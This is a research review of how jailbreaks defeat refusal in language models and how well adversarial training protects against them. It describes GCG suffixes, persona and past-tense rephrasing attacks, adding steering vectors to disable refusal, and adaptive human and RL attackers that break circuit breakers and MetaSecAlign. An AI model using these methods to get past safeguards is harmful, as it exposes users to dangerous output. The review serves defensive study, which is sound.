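The pattern was similar when suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 were tried on Qwen. A one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.1, and the same increase in orthogonal shift multiplied them by 2.5. Suffixes from Qwen rarely worked on Llama 3.2, so the researchers found no reliable relationship in that direction.

One experiment gives some evidence that pushing the model away from refusal helps suffixes succeed. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded this push, and the number of successful request–suffix pairs on Llama 3.2 rose from 552 to 855 out of 40,000. This was the best of six settings, and the two with the strongest reward did worse than ordinary GCG.

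Rewording a request can also change how strongly it activates the refusal direction. On Qwen and Llama 3.2, rephrasings that activated it more strongly were slightly harder to jailbreak with suffixes. The correlations were only −0.08 and −0.18, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of attack defeat refusal in the same way.

### Cancelling one jailbreak with another's vector

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) is the most direct test of whether the two kinds of attack defeat refusal in the same way. They studied 25 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each kind that worked well enough, they computed a jailbreak vector, the average difference between the activations with and without the jailbreak, at a middle layer and on the last token of the instruction.

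If different jailbreaks change the model in similar ways, subtracting the vector for one should also stop others. The researchers tested each vector on 20 examples of every kind of jailbreak, subtracting it at every token while the model ran. All the examples had worked before, so the starting success rate was 100%. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, with the vector subtracted. The Italian averages are calculated from the paper's results for individual jailbreaks.

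| Vector subtracted | Vicuna 13B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIM, an amoral persona | 3.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Request for a Wikipedia article | 13.1 | 10.0 | 0.4 |
| Translation into Italian | 36.2 | 15.4 | 4.2 |
| Random vector of the same size | 66.2 | 56.5 | 61.3 |

The GCG vector stopped every readable jailbreak tested on these three models. The vectors from readable jailbreaks also stopped nearly all the GCG prompts, although the vector from one distraction technique left 15% of them working on Vicuna 7B. The researchers left GCG out of the test on MPT because it rarely worked on that model. The vectors also pointed in related directions. Their cosine similarities were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

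The Italian control weakens this evidence for a shared route. Translating a request into Italian jailbroke Qwen only 0.9% of the time, yet subtracting the Italian vector reduced the success of other jailbreaks to 4.2%. So a vector can stop jailbreaks even when it comes from an ineffective one. Each vector measures a departure from a plainly worded harmful request, so subtracting it may just push the model back toward the state in which it normally refuses. The evidence for a shared route is stronger on Vicuna 13B, where the Italian vector worked much less well than the others.

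The tests that subtracted these vectors used only harmful requests, so they can't rule out that subtracting some of the vectors would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests had the opposite effect. The GCG vector produced success rates of 78.6% on Vicuna 13B and 92.9% on Qwen, compared with 2.9% and 0% for a random vector. So the vectors can be used to turn refusal off as well as on.

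Ball and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks work by making requests seem less harmful to the model. Most successful jailbreaks did weaken a harmfulness signal, but those that weakened it more weren't reliably more successful. On Qwen, a jailbreak that has the model act as an evil confidant worked 96.9% of the time but weakened the signal less than several others did. The researchers regard this part of their evidence as correlational. They took the signal from the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues measured refusal, so it may mix recognition of harm with the decision to refuse.

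### Predicting success on unseen attacks

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict which prompts would succeed, and found evidence that attacks defeat refusal in different ways inside the model. Their dataset contains 10,800 attempts, made from 300 harmful requests in their original form and under 35 kinds of attack. The attacks include GCG, AutoDAN, personas, encoded text and instructions to begin with an agreeable phrase.

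The researchers ran the prompts on five models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained linear and nonlinear probes on the activations at the last prompt token, before the model wrote anything. When the training and test data contained the same kinds of attack, the probes were more than 80% accurate on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Ministral, and at least 70% on Gemma and Qwen, compared with 50% for guessing.

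To test the probes on unseen kinds of attack, they took the ten most successful attacks, trained probes on nine and tested them on the tenth, repeating this for each attack. Average accuracy on the missing attack was usually below 70%, and many individual probes did worse than guessing. The probes did better only on Ministral, a model without explicit safety training.

This suggests that no simple signal predicts the success of every attack. But a probe could also do well on familiar attacks by detecting their format. If one persona usually works and another kind of attack usually fails, a probe can predict many outcomes just by distinguishing the two. That wouldn't help with an unfamiliar attack, even if all successful attacks eventually suppress the same refusal signal. Training and testing probes to predict success within each kind of attack, with equal numbers of successes and failures,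 would help rule this out.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to change the models' activations. Their most effective nonlinear intervention nearly doubled the success rate of harmful requests, and the reverse intervention made the models comply less often, so the probes had found information that can affect refusal. The researchers didn't find a universal signal, but they note that one may exist that these probes can't detect.

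The probe results don't necessarily contradict those of Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery. Pushing the model back toward refusal can stop many attacks without showing how each one weakened refusal. A probe trained on one attack, however, may detect an early change that other attacks don't share. Both results would make sense if the attacks changed the model in different ways at first but ended up affecting the same decision. The probes' average accuracy on unseen attacks also covers many kinds of attack, so it doesn't show whether probes trained on readable prompts can predict GCG's success.

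### How suffixes take over attention

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced how GCG suffixes work in more detail on Gemma 2 2B. In 1,000 successful attacks, they blocked the chat-template tokens just before the reply from attending to the suffix, and nearly all the attacks then failed. Most still failed even when the researchers started the model's reply with agreement for it, so the suffix does more than get the model to begin that way.

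They also tried the reverse, using 300 pairs of failed and successful attacks on the same request. When they copied the attention output at these template tokens from the successful attack into the failed one, most of the failed attacks worked. These few tokens are therefore an important part of how GCG defeats refusal.

To measure how much of this attention output comes from the suffix, write $\mathbf{y}_i$ for the contribution of token $i$ at the last template token and $\mathbf{y}$ for the sum over all tokens. The dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

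$$D_T = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{y}_i, \mathbf{y} \right\rangle}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}.$$

The scores for all tokens add up to 1. If the suffix contributes (3, 1) and everything else contributes (1, −1), the total is (4, 0) and the suffix has a dominance of 12/16, or 75%.

In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds of suffix tested on the same 30 harmful requests. The other suffixes were random text, irrelevant text, formatting instructions, harmless instructions about how to begin, and a handwritten jailbreak demanding agreement and cooperation. Successful GCG suffixes also greatly reduced the contribution of the harmful request.

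More universal suffixes tended to be more dominant. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between universality and dominance was 0.55 at layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The relationship remained among only the attempts that the model refused, so it wasn't just a consequence of successful attacks.

Interventions again support a causal role for attention to the suffix. Adding a term to GCG's loss that rewards this attention raised the average share of requests that a suffix could jailbreak from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma 2 and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1. In a separate test, reducing the top 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to a tenth of their strength cut GCG's success rate on Gemma 2 from 60.0% to 9.3%, while accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by only one percentage point.

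This evidence favours a partly separate route for GCG, because its suffixes take over attention to an unusual degree. But the comparison includes only one handwritten jailbreak and no rewriting attacks or persuasion prompts. GCG suffixes also began with higher dominance when they were initialized from handwritten jailbreaks, so the difference may be one of degree. The researchers tested the attention-based defense on GCG prompts, and testing it on personas and PAIR would show whether those attacks rely on the same mechanism.

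### Personas, rewritten requests and code

Readable jailbreaks don't all affect a model in the same way either. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, separated two signals in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the template token after it, with directions computed from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They then compared successful examples of three attacks, including CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a code-completion task. At layer 27 of Llama, the results were:

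| Prompt | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN, a persona without rules | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed |

On this measure, Llama can represent a persona prompt as harmful without refusing it, while PAIR makes the model represent the request as less harmful. PAIR also succeeded while the refusal direction was active, which does not fit the strict shared-route hypothesis or the paper's statement that successful attacks suppress refusal.

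Other work suggests that rewording can suppress refusal too. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) breaks activations into many smaller features. When paraphrasing got a harmful request past the model, the refusal features became less active, but they changed little when the model refused. The two studies used different attacks and measured refusal differently, so it isn't clear whether they disagree.

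Chua and colleagues omitted GCG because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed it. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial suffix suppressed refusal, and they mention earlier work in which such suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness. If both findings apply to the same models, GCG is closer to the DAN persona than to PAIR. This could help explain why R2D2 resisted templates better than rewriting attacks in the original HarmBench tests. Measuring GCG, personas and PAIR on one model with the same two directions would test this explanation.

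The differences became smaller once the model began to answer. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, DAN and PAIR strongly activated directions for harmfulness and refusal, much as harmful answers to plain requests did. CodeAttack activated them more weakly. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model often detects the harmful content as it writes but doesn't stop. This may be why training against harmful replies, as in Safe Unlearning, can protect against several kinds of jailbreak.

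### Measurements before and after training

Chua and colleagues also measured these signals before and after training with their method, HARC, which trains the model to activate both directions on harmful prompts and replies, and neither on harmless ones. The harmful training prompts were plain requests paired with refusals. After training, persona and PAIR prompts moved close to plain harmful requests on both measures, but CodeAttack prompts stayed close to harmless ones.

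On Llama 3.1, HARC reduced PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 6.0% and that of persuasion prompts from 65.5% to 1.0%, but CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced PAIR's rate to 4.7% and persuasion's to 3.7%, so most of the protection on Llama did not require HARC's special loss, which trains the shared signal directly. HARC's clearer advantage was that it refused fewer harmless XSTest requests, 3.5% compared with 23.9% after ordinary refusal training. On Qwen, HARC also protected much better against persuasion prompts, which succeeded 4.0% of the time compared with 27.5% after ordinary refusal training.

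In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared the original Llama 2 7B Chat with one version trained on embedding shifts and another trained on activation shifts. For each version, they computed a refusal direction from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, removed it and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. The original model still refused 20.4% of the requests, the embedding-trained version 38.1% and the activation-trained version 16.9%.

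Embedding training therefore made refusal less dependent on a single direction. The small difference between the original and activation-trained versions could be due to chance, since their confidence intervals overlap. But activation training did change how the model represented refusal. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless instructions, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding training. A refusal direction taken from the activation-trained model was also the most effective at disabling refusal in all three versions.

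Abbas and colleagues tested only the removal of refusal directions, not suffixes or readable jailbreaks, so their results can't show whether a change in the refusal signal improved protection against either kind of attack.

None of these studies made the same measurements before and after training on GCG suffixes alone or persuasion prompts alone. R2D2 would be a good starting point because its weights are available and its weaknesses are well known. Researchers could train a copy of its base model on the same requests without suffixes, then compare the refusal signal in both models under new GCG and PAIR attacks. If suffix training protects a shared signal, refusal should stay more active in R2D2 than in the copy under both attacks. A difference only under GCG would suggest that suffix training probably blocks only one way of suppressing refusal.

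## Why do models trained against worst-case perturbations still fail on ordinary rephrasings?

Training against worst-case perturbations teaches a model to refuse inputs near each training prompt, but an ordinary rephrasing can be far from all of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) that this is why adversarially trained models remain easy to break, and that training should cover a wider range of natural prompts. Their experiments support this for prompts generated by another model. The evidence is weaker for rewriting attacks, and they did not test human-written templates or persuasion prompts.

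### Requests in the past tense

The best-known example dates from 2024. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. The questions had no suffix, persona or argument. For each request the researchers made up to 20 attempts, and they repeated the experiment with questions about the future. With GPT-4 as the judge, the success rates in percent were:

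| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 88 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 27 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 23 | 98 | 94 |

R2D2, which had been trained against GCG suffixes, did worst. The 20 attempts partly explain these high rates, but a single attempt worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. The rates also depended on the judge. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, only 56% of the requests counted as successful on R2D2 and 65% on GPT-4o.

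Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the models fail because their refusal training contained few requests in the past tense. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, then attacked it with past-tense versions of the other 50. When the refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero. But the model also refused 22% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, up from 3%. With 2% refusals, the attack still worked 24% of the time, but the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests.

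This protects against one kind of rephrasing, but developers can't list every kind in advance. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) looked for other kinds by having a model write questions that might have led to given harmful answers, without telling it to produce a jailbreak. With 1,000 questions per request, at least one worked on GPT-4o for 89 of 100 requests, compared with 67 for simple paraphrases.

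But on average only 36 of the 1,000 questions and 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases worked. GPT-4o therefore handled most rewordings safely, and an attacker needed many attempts to find the exceptions. The judge also received the new question instead of the original request, so some successes may be answers to milder questions.

### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues explain these failures using the robust loss, which is the worst loss an attacker can cause by changing a prompt within fixed limits. For a prompt $x$, a harmful reply $y$, a model with weights $\theta$ and a set $\Delta$ of permitted shifts to the prompt's embeddings, it is

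$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(x, y; \theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\bigl(p_\theta(y \mid x + \delta)\bigr).$$

A high loss means that some permitted shift makes the harmful reply likely. Let $\tilde{q}$ be the distribution of natural prompts and replies, restricted to harmful replies. The population robust risk is the average robust loss over this whole distribution, while the empirical robust risk is the average over the $n$ pairs in the training set:

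$$R_{\text{pop}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \tilde{q}}\bigl[\ell_{\text{rob}}(x, y; \theta)\bigr], \qquad R_{\text{emp}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_{\text{rob}}(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

In practice, the attack used in training may miss the worst shift. With $\hat{R}$ for the average loss under the shifts it does find, the difference between what the developer measures and the population risk has two parts:

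$$R_{\text{pop}} - \hat{R} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{emp}} - \hat{R})}_{\text{missed shifts}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{emp}})}_{\text{missed prompts}}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\hat{R}$ is 0.1, the value under the worst shifts is 0.3, and the average over all natural prompts is 0.9. Missed shifts account for 0.2 of the 0.8 gap, and missed prompts account for the other 0.6. A stronger search around the training prompts would reduce only the 0.2. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods concentrated on missed shifts and neglected missed prompts. WARDEN, Zhang and colleagues' refinement of CAT, has the same limit because it gives more weight to hard training examples but adds no new wordings.

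The two errors correspond to two kinds of prompt. A data-specific prompt is likely to come before a harmful reply in natural text. Such a prompt should work on many models, because different models learn from much of the same text. A model-specific prompt is unlikely to come before a harmful reply in natural text, but it works on a particular model.

Hu and colleagues class GCG suffixes as model-specific, along with Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes a request's spelling and capitalization until one version works. When they took attacks that had worked on Llama 3 8B and tried them on five other models, prompts generated to resemble natural text transferred much better than GCG or Best-of-N prompts. The distinction is a matter of degree, however, since some of Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on models from several companies.

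A prompt can also be readable without being natural in this sense. Few people would write a long persona template except to jailbreak a model, so Addepalli and colleagues place handwritten jailbreaks far from natural text. A model that handled all natural prompts safely might therefore still fail against handwritten jailbreaks.

### Distributional adversarial training

Hu and colleagues' method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), tries to reduce both errors. It gets new prompts from a diffusion language model. Most chat models write from left to right and predict a reply from a prompt. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order, so it can also predict a prompt from a reply. DAT has four steps:

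1. Take 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, each with a harmful reply that agrees to help.
2. For each reply, use the diffusion model to generate 1,000 prompts that could have come before it.
3. Try these prompts on the model that needs protection and keep the 16 that get the most harmful answers.
4. Train the model on the resulting 1,600 prompts with a version of CAT, which adds the embedding shifts.

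The training loss also includes a term that keeps the model's answers to ordinary prompts close to what they were before training. Filters that block improbable text would probably miss adversarial prompts generated by diffusion language models, since *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) reports that these prompts are about as predictable as ordinary ones.

Hu and colleagues prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts in place of natural ones. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the robust risk when the diffusion model supplies the prompts. The proof makes two assumptions. The robust loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the generated prompts for a harmful reply differ from the natural ones by at most $\epsilon$, averaged over harmful replies. The difference is measured by total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions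 give to any set of prompts. Then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\epsilon.$$

For one reply, replacing one distribution of prompts with another at distance $d$ changes the average of a loss between $-M$ and $M$ by at most $2Md$. Averaging over the replies gives the bound. For example, if $M$ is 5 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the two risks differ by at most 1.

This motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works. Hu and colleagues do not measure $\epsilon$. They also removed CAT's cut-offs on the loss, and without them a loss based on log-probabilities has no fixed limit $M$. Keeping only the 16 most effective prompts also changes the prompt distribution. The theorem doesn't cover the error from training on a finite sample. Finally, the risk is an average, while an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

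### Results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5

The tests used 100 requests from JailbreakBench and counted a request as broken if any attempt succeeded. The attacks had 1,024 generated prompts per request, 1,000 Best-of-N variations or 20 rounds of PAIR. For Llama 3 8B, the results in percent were:

| Training | GCG | Best-of-N | Generated prompts | PAIR | At least one attack | Harmless XSTest requests answered |
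|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 99 | 98 | 30 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 13 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Generated prompts, no shifts | 20 | 88 | 23 | 13 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 8 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT stopped nearly all the GCG and Best-of-N attacks but reduced the success of generated prompts by only 10%. Training on generated prompts without embedding shifts reduced the success of generated prompts by 77% but that of Best-of-N attacks by only 11%. This is good evidence that the two parts of DAT protect against different attacks.

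GCG is a partial exception, because training on generated prompts alone halved its success rate. The training may have transferred from readable prompts to suffixes, or the model may have learned to refuse the harmful requests themselves. Hu and colleagues report no control trained on plain requests without shifts.

DAT combined most of the protection from both parts. At least one attack succeeded on 36% of requests, a measure Hu and colleagues call "Best-of-All" ASR. Over-refusal doesn't explain its advantage over CAT on Llama 3, since both models answered 46.4% of the harmless XSTest requests. Generated prompts succeeded 32% of the time against DAT and 23% against training without shifts, but a difference of nine requests could easily come from variation between training runs.

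On Qwen2.5 14B, generated prompts succeeded 99% of the time before training, 92% after CAT and 14% after DAT. The at-least-one ASR was 93% for CAT and 18% for DAT. DAT also made this model more cautious. After DAT, it answered 46.4% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 54.4% after CAT and 74.8% for the original model. Its accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 86.2% to 81.6%.

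When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts they trained on from 1 to 16 per request, the attack's success rate on Llama 3 fell from 54% to 22%, while the share of harmless requests answered stayed at about 40%. More training data can't explain the whole improvement, because the success rate was 61% when they trained on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective.

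They interpret this as evidence that the prompts must come from the natural distribution of harmful requests. But the least effective prompts may not have expressed the harmful request, so training the model to refuse them would teach it little. Training on 16 effective persuasion prompts per request would better test whether naturalness matters.

### Does the explanation extend to human-written jailbreaks?

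DAT's largest improvement was against prompts written by a diffusion model, as its training prompts were, though the requests were different. Hu and colleagues cite past-tense questions and translation as examples of the problem, but don't test either.

CAT's 88% also overstates how often a typical user would succeed, because it reflects many attempts per request. If each of 1,024 independent prompts had a 0.2% chance of success, 87% of requests would be broken. But the kind of prompt matters too, since about as many Best-of-N variations never broke the CAT-trained model.

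The tested version of *MixAT*'s Llama 3 model had trained on readable persuasion prompts and GCG examples, but generated prompts still broke it on 77% of requests. This may be because training on one style of readable prompt doesn't protect well against another. Hu and colleagues instead suggest that it failed because it relied on model-specific attacks such as GCG. However, GCG prompts made up only a tenth of its training examples, and its persuasion prompts were not optimized against any model.

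*CHASE* (2026) supports this more directly by comparing two versions of a model trained in the same way but on different readable attacks. One was trained on prompts from an attacker model that had learned through reinforcement learning, and the other on PAIR prompts. Training reduced attack success by an average of 43.2% for the first version and 28.6% for the second. The PAIR-trained version resisted PAIR well but trailed the other version most on AutoDAN, TAP and persuasion prompts.

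The PAIR results in Hu and colleagues' experiment don't separate the two errors, because the attack's success rate was 13% both after CAT and after training on generated prompts alone. DAT lowered it to 8%, a difference of only five requests. CAT had little room to improve here, whereas in *MixAT*'s tests PAIR succeeded on 70% of requests against the CAT-trained Llama 3. The two CAT models had different training settings, but PAIR may also have been weaker in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

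Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, re-tested the released DAT models with their own version of PAIR, which was much stronger. The attack success rates in percent were:

| Model | PAIR, original test | PAIR, re-test | Generated prompts, original test | Generated prompts, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 70 | 98 | 99 |
| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 15 | 56 | 94 | 92 |
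| Llama 3 8B with DAT | 8 | 38 | 32 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45 | 92 | 99 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 14B with DAT | 0 | 35 | 14 | 11 |

In the re-test, DAT reduced PAIR's success by 46% on Llama 3 and 62% on Qwen, while it reduced the success of generated prompts by 85% and 89%. The at-least-one ASR was 47% on Llama 3 and 44% on Qwen, so the original Qwen result of 18% was much too low. DAT still resisted PAIR better than LAT did. But the re-test did not include a CAT-trained model, so it can't show whether the generated prompts or the embedding shifts provided this protection.

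The explanation is therefore convincing for generated prompts and plausible for readable attacks in general. Researchers could test it on human-written jailbreaks with fairly little work, since the three trained versions of Llama 3 already separate the effects of prompts and shifts. They could run human-written templates, persuasion prompts and past-tense questions on each version. If the explanation is right, training on generated prompts should help more than CAT against past-tense questions, though not necessarily against long persona templates.

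### Learning one fixed refusal

DAT widens the range of prompts in training, but it still trains the model toward a fixed refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues sampled 100,000 replies from the DAT version of Qwen to plain harmful requests, and 99.66% were identical. The original model almost never repeated itself. The DAT version also flatly refused 112 of XSTest's 250 harmless requests, always in the same words. It gave the usual refusal a higher probability than the original model did, but gave other ways of refusing a much lower probability. It apparently learned to produce a particular sentence more than to refuse in general.

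When researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a harmful answer and let the DAT version of Qwen continue, it almost never refused. It usually stopped early or repeated the same token, and it complied in a small share of cases. Training on more prompts doesn't solve this problem, because the model also needs to learn what to do partway through a harmful reply.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues' method, adversarial self-distillation, provides some of that training. The model answers an attack prompt, and wherever the answer is harmful, training moves its next-word probabilities toward those it would have had after the plain request. Two rounds on the DAT version of Qwen lowered the at-least-one ASR from 44% to 1%, but the share of harmless XSTest requests answered also fell, from 50.0% to 35.2%. The training included the same kinds of attack as the test, including PAIR, so the 1% is weak evidence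 about how the model would handle a new kind of rephrasing.

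## Does the measured protection hold against attackers who adapt?

The measured protection usually holds only in part. When attackers can adapt, success rates often rise from a few percent to more than half, and sometimes to nearly 100%. The main evidence comes from people who attacked models over several turns and from automated attackers that learned from a defence's responses. The two main studies show that a fixed test can badly overstate protection, but they don't measure transfer between the two kinds of attack, because neither included a model trained only on optimized suffixes or only on semantic jailbreaks.

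### Why a low attack success rate is only a lower bound

A test tries a set of attacks $T$ from the much larger set $A$ that an attacker could use. If the judge is accurate, the best attack in the test can't do better than the best attack available:

$$\max_{a \in T} \text{ASR}(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} \text{ASR}(a).$$

A measured rate of 5% therefore means that attackers can succeed at least 5% of the time, and it sets no upper limit.

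The relative reduction compares two of these lower bounds, from before and after training. People usually write or optimize attacks for undefended models, so the first bound is often close to the true vulnerability, while the second may be far below it. If so, the measured reduction is larger than the true one.

An example from prompt injection shows how large this error can be. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B and MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model trained to ignore instructions hidden in the text it processes. The researchers used a fixed attack template and then an adaptive search of up to 800 queries.

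| Attack | Llama 3.3 70B (%) | MetaSecAlign (%) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 35 | 5 | 86% |
| Adaptive search | 100 | 96 | 4% |

The same error can make protection appear to transfer in either direction. After a model is trained against persuasion prompts, replayed suffixes can fail just because the weights have changed, as probably happened with PAP-AT on Zephyr.

After suffix training, old jailbreak templates can fail until an attacker sees the refusals and rewords the templates. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) reports an attack, adapted to R2D2, that combined readable text with an optimized suffix. It succeeded on all 50 requests tested, while the best earlier attack had succeeded on 61% of a different set of requests.

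### People attacking over several turns

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced red-teamers attacked four defended versions of Llama 3 8B through a chat interface. The LAT model was trained on shifted activations, and DERTA was trained to refuse even partway through a harmful reply. RR used Circuit Breaker training, and CYGNET is a closed model that also uses circuit breaking.

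At least six people worked on each defence. For each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, one person had 30 minutes to get a harmful answer, with no limit on the number of messages. A second person started from scratch if the first had only partly succeeded, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Defence | People | At least one of six automated attacks | GCG | PAIR |
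|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 5.8 |
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 5.4 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| CYGNET | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The automated results for CYGNET come from its makers, who may have used a different system prompt, so they aren't directly comparable with the human results.

According to the paper's abstract, human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks broke less than 10% of the time. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but people broke RR less than 70% of the time, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks.

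The LAT result is the most relevant to transfer. People broke the LAT-trained model on three-quarters of the behaviours, even though it resisted both GCG and PAIR. PAIR is evidently a poor stand-in for a skilled person, at least at HarmBench's default settings.

Li and colleagues excluded defences, such as R2D2, that were trained against one particular attack. They also report no human attacks on the original Llama 3 8B, so their results can't show how much LAT reduced the success of human attacks. One red-teamer thought the LAT model was only marginally harder to break than ordinary Llama 3, while others found it harder than most models they had attacked.

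The comparison between human and automated attacks is also uneven. Human attackers could hold a conversation, change the model's temperature setting and judge their own progress. GCG had access to the model's weights but only a fixed number of search steps. Lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the humans' high success rates, because the red-teamer, a reviewer and GPT-4o all had to agree that each jailbreak had worked. GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved.

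Automated results also didn't predict which defence people would find harder to break. CYGNET looked stronger than RR under automated attacks, but people broke it more often. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) offers some contrary evidence. It compares attacks that experts put together from a pool of components with random combinations from the same pool. The experts succeeded more often, but the ranking of ten pairs of model and harm category was nearly the same under both methods (rank correlation 0.93). A low-effort test may predict relative weaknesses well when the stronger attack uses similar components, and less well when the stronger attack is of a different kind.

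### Was it the people or the number of turns?

About 92% of the successful human attacks on HarmBench behaviors took more than one turn. But Li and colleagues never limited anyone to a single message, so we can't tell how often several turns were necessary.

An automated multi-turn attack can defeat at least one of these defences. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), a program ran Crescendo, a gradual multi-turn attack, on RR. It made 20 attempts for each of ten harmful objectives and succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than on the original Llama 3. Earlier tests of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of 3.8% for unseen single-turn attacks. The automated attack's success rate is close to the 51.7% that people achieved, although the requests and the scoring differed.

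Human wording can also work without a live conversation. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) condensed each successful conversation from Li and colleagues' study into a single prompt. On GPT-4o, the original conversations succeeded 71.5% of the time and the single prompts 68.2% to 85.8%, depending on the format. On Llama 3 70B, the rates were 67.0% for the conversations and 59.2% to 63.1% for the single prompts. The paper's main reported gain, 17.5 points, uses the best of three formats for each conversation. The experiment tested ordinary models with conversations that had already worked elsewhere, so it can't show how single prompts would do against LAT or RR.

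*MultiBreak* (2026) reports that multi-turn conversations jailbreak models more often than single-turn adversarial prompts with the same harmful intents, and that adding turns raises the success rate further. However, the single-turn prompts were generated with a different method, and the quality of that method could explain some of the gap.

An attack's measured success also depends on how much search it is allowed. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five automated multi-turn attacks on 159 HarmBench behaviours while holding turns, retries and the number of messages fixed. Some attacks lost much of their advantage under these conditions, and changing the judge also changed the ranking. How an attack wrote its prompts made more difference than how it revised failed prompts or decided when to start again.

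None of these studies tested the same defended model against both people and automated attackers, each with one message and with several. Without that comparison, researchers can't separate the effect of using human attackers from the effect of allowing several turns. The 75.4% on LAT therefore reflects the combined effect of skilled people, several turns and up to 90 minutes of work per behaviour.

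### Attackers that learn from the defence

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Nine add instructions, filters or hidden checks around a model. The other three, Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, change the model through training. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injection.

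For Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the researchers trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning, updating its weights according to which prompts worked. In each of five rounds, the attacker proposed a prompt and received the defended model's response and a score. It succeeded on 100% of the HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers and in every case tested against StruQ. For MetaSecAlign, the researchers used the search that succeeded 96% of the time. They checked the successes by hand because an attacker trained on a score can learn to exploit the scoring instead of breaking the defense.

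Success rates against Circuit Breaker training in these studies were therefore 2.9% for GCG at default settings, 51.7% for people and 100% for the trained attacker. The exact models and requests differed, but a developer who ran only GCG could have missed nearly all of this vulnerability.

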